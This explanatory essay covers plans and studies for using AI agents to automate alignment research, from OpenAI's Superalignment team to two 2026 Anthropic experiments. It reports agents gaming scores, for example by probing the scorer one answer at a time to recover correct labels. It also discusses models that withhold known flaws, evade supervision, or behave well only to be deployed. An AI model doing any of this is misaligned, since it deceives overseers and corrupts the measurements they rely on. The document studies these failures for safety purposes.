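A team can respond to any of these without abandoning experiments. While the others keep testing, one or two people might work out what the measurement is supposed to show. If they come up with a better test, the team can run it on the next model.

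## Using automated researchers

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. It would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would then ask this system to figure out how to align superintelligence.

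This objective is indirect, because building an automated researcher doesn't by itself make any other model safe. The researcher has to find a method that works, and people have to be able to tell that it works before they rely on it. OpenAI planned to have other AI systems help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, an approach called "scalable oversight". OpenAI also planned to search the automated researcher's behaviour and internals for problems, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

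OpenAI admitted in a footnote that models might generalise badly once deployed, or learn to detect and undermine supervision. A worst-case researcher has to plan for both. Suppose the automated researcher proposes a training method and knows of a flaw that no human would find. The plan works only if the automated researcher mentions the flaw, and ARC calls the problem of getting a model to do that ELK. OpenAI hoped this would be easier with a system of roughly human ability than with a superintelligence.

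### Starting with what people can check

Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for this approach in a 2025 essay. He wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build this, and he thinks it is probably much easier. He also worries that if companies automate the research that makes AI more capable while safety still depends on slow, scarce humans, the humans probably won't have enough time.

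An AI could be capable of good research and still not produce it, even if it isn't scheming. It might cheat on its tests or flatter its reviewers, or its reviewers might have no idea what to make of its work. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people can check it:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Lowering the rate of reward hacking |
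| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, sometimes mathematics | Finding out how a model represents a concept |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Judging a plan that nobody can test yet |

The categories depend on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations.

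People have a good record of judging normal science but a poor one of settling disputes in philosophy or about the distant future. Carlsmith would therefore automate the checkable work first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways of checking everything else, such as testing whether listening to two AIs debate helps people reach the right answer, or looking for signs of sabotage inside a model. Better checks would make it safer to automate conceptual research too. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level automated researcher without major untestable ideas, though he expects people will need some on the way to a safe superintelligence.

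The least certain step is going from work people can check to work they can't. Experimenters can show that debate helps people with questions that have known answers, but they have to assume it also helps when nobody knows the answer. Carlsmith grants that a crowd of average online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, however cleverly someone divided up the task. But he argues that the first automated researchers only have to match top experts, so the people judging them wouldn't be as far behind as those workers would be.

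### Clients who can't judge the expert

John Wentworth had already argued that the people giving the instructions would be the main problem. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position. He argues that a better expert doesn't help much, because the client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud.

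Such a client may also not notice that anything has gone wrong, and so can't improve the result by trial and error. Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to hand over alignment research to learn more about alignment first, especially the parts that today's methods don't address, and even partial knowledge should help.

Critics replied that people successfully pay others for intellectual work all the time, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A reviewer added that if this were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anybody that they had. This is a good reply to the claim that outsourcing can't work at all. But the reviewer also thought outsourcing would require great caution, including safeguards against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

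Wentworth raised another objection in reply to Carlsmith: experiments also depend on conceptual work. When he tried to find out how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters after releasing them, some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. He thinks the lower figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that the experimenters had assumed it left by being reabsorbed. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers, so someone has to ask whether each experiment measures what the experimenters think it does. Wentworth expects that some alignment experiments have the same problem.

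Carlsmith agreed that normal science needs this kind of thinking, but said people could probably test Wentworth's explanation if an AI suggested it. Wentworth answered that this only helps when the AI makes the suggestion. He said he can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but if the AI says the paper looks fine, he can't check that nothing is missing.

In ARC's game, an AI would be easier to trust as a breaker than as a builder, because people can check any counterexample it reports. If it reports none, the proposal may be sound, or the AI may have missed a flaw or withheld one.

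Carlsmith also pointed out that companies will face the same difficulty when they automate biology or research on AI capabilities, so they have good commercial reasons to solve it. Wentworth roughly agreed. Another reader noted that a company can eventually judge its capabilities research by how much money its models make, and can try again after a failure, while alignment researchers may have only human judgement to go on and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research may be easier to automate, which was one reason he wanted limits on how fast companies develop AI capabilities.

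In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Josh Clymer proposes a way to train an AI to do better research than its trainers could. They would reward it for how it handles evidence rather than for reaching the conclusions they favour. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then withhold the alignment research of 2020–2025 from the training data and see how much of it the AI rediscovers.

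That would be an informative test of ability. But Clymer says his proposal fails if the model is egregiously misaligned from the start, or becomes so as its research gets harder. He expects experiments on models of about human ability to rule this out, and doubts that anyone will need Christiano's theoretical proposals. If those experiments can't rule it out, his method would leave developers with a persuasive automated researcher they have no reason to trust.

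### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, who had moved there from OpenAI, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. They asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem on which results can be scored. The weak model stands in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

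They measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score).

The best score is what the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Agents did better when each had a different, loosely described direction to explore. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches.

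The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the larger model, and they hadn't tried the obvious alternatives.

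The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked. Because they could submit predictions as often as they liked, some agents found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test such methods on entirely new datasets. The researchers could recognise these tricks because they knew what the task was for, which gives some support to Wentworth's advice.

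### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including flattery, deception and reward hacking (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce each behaviour in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

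Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. This penalizes a method that makes little progress on one benchmark. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero.

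The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. General ability suffered somewhat, with scores for following instructions falling in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check missed these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

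For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours on the task and contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

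Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The results on unseen benchmarks show that the improvements were real, but not that the agents had better ideas than the humans. Chen and colleagues think the result supports dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

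They also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with April's result, where assigned directions helped, but the problems and setups were different.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This test is closer to OpenAI's original idea because a weaker model was helping to align a stronger one. But Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% score may overstate how good its work was.

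Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about automated researchers that would try hard to avoid it.

### Research without a score

Both studies gave the agents only problems that could be scored. Chen and colleagues name scalable oversight and ELK as examples of the harder-to-supervise work they left out. This approach also can't be used on new or rare failures until somebody builds a benchmark for them. The August study's deception benchmarks tested whether a model under pressure states something it privately believes is false. A model that behaves well in every test because it wants to be deployed could get a perfect score. The study also didn't check whether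 the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The two studies are therefore good evidence for the first half of Carlsmith's argument, that AI can already do some of the alignment research that people can score. They don't test the second half, that this work makes conceptual research safe to automate. Wen and colleagues think a general solution to their problem would help, because people could then train AI on work they can't grade. The failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents hadn't found one.

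How much automation speeds up the field depends on how much of the work people still have to do. One commenter on Clymer's essay thought AI that could do week-long machine learning tasks, but not come up with interesting ideas, might make safety research five to ten times faster. Another objected that this would require over 90% of the research to consist of such tasks. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. If AI could do only half, research would go twice as fast, regardless of the number of agents.

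### Thinking ahead and automating the rest

Christiano wants to prepare a backup plan in advance, partly because automated researchers would still leave some work to humans. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that conceptual research by AI may still be "slop", optimised to look good in the short term, when people need it most. Even very competent AI systems would have little calendar time and might struggle to divide up the work. People might take too long to understand an unfamiliar solution well enough to trust it.

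This argument is weaker if AI becomes good at conceptual research before existing methods fail. Carlsmith finds current models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But preparation could still be useful even then, because people who had thought about the problem would be better at commissioning research from AI and would have problems ready to hand over. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good measurements, which requires people who know what they want to measure.

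ARC is trying to automate its own technical work. At first, it only invited automation engineers to express interest and had no timeline for hiring any. By summer 2026, its researchers were using AI extensively, and ARC was advertising for an automation lead to build better tools, get access to models and computing power, and automate its work as quickly as possible.

The matching sampling principle makes some of this work easy to score, because researchers can check whether an agent's estimator performs at least as well as random sampling. ARC can also generate new random networks for every test, so an agent would gain little by extracting the answers to an old test. An agent working on ELK in 2022 would not have had a score like this.

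However, an agent told only to reduce the error might run the network on carefully chosen inputs, as some entrants in ARC's contest did, so a person would still have to decide whether its method counts as mechanistic. There is no score for the question of what a model should be aligned to, and an automation lead could make ARC's work on estimators much faster without making progress on that question.
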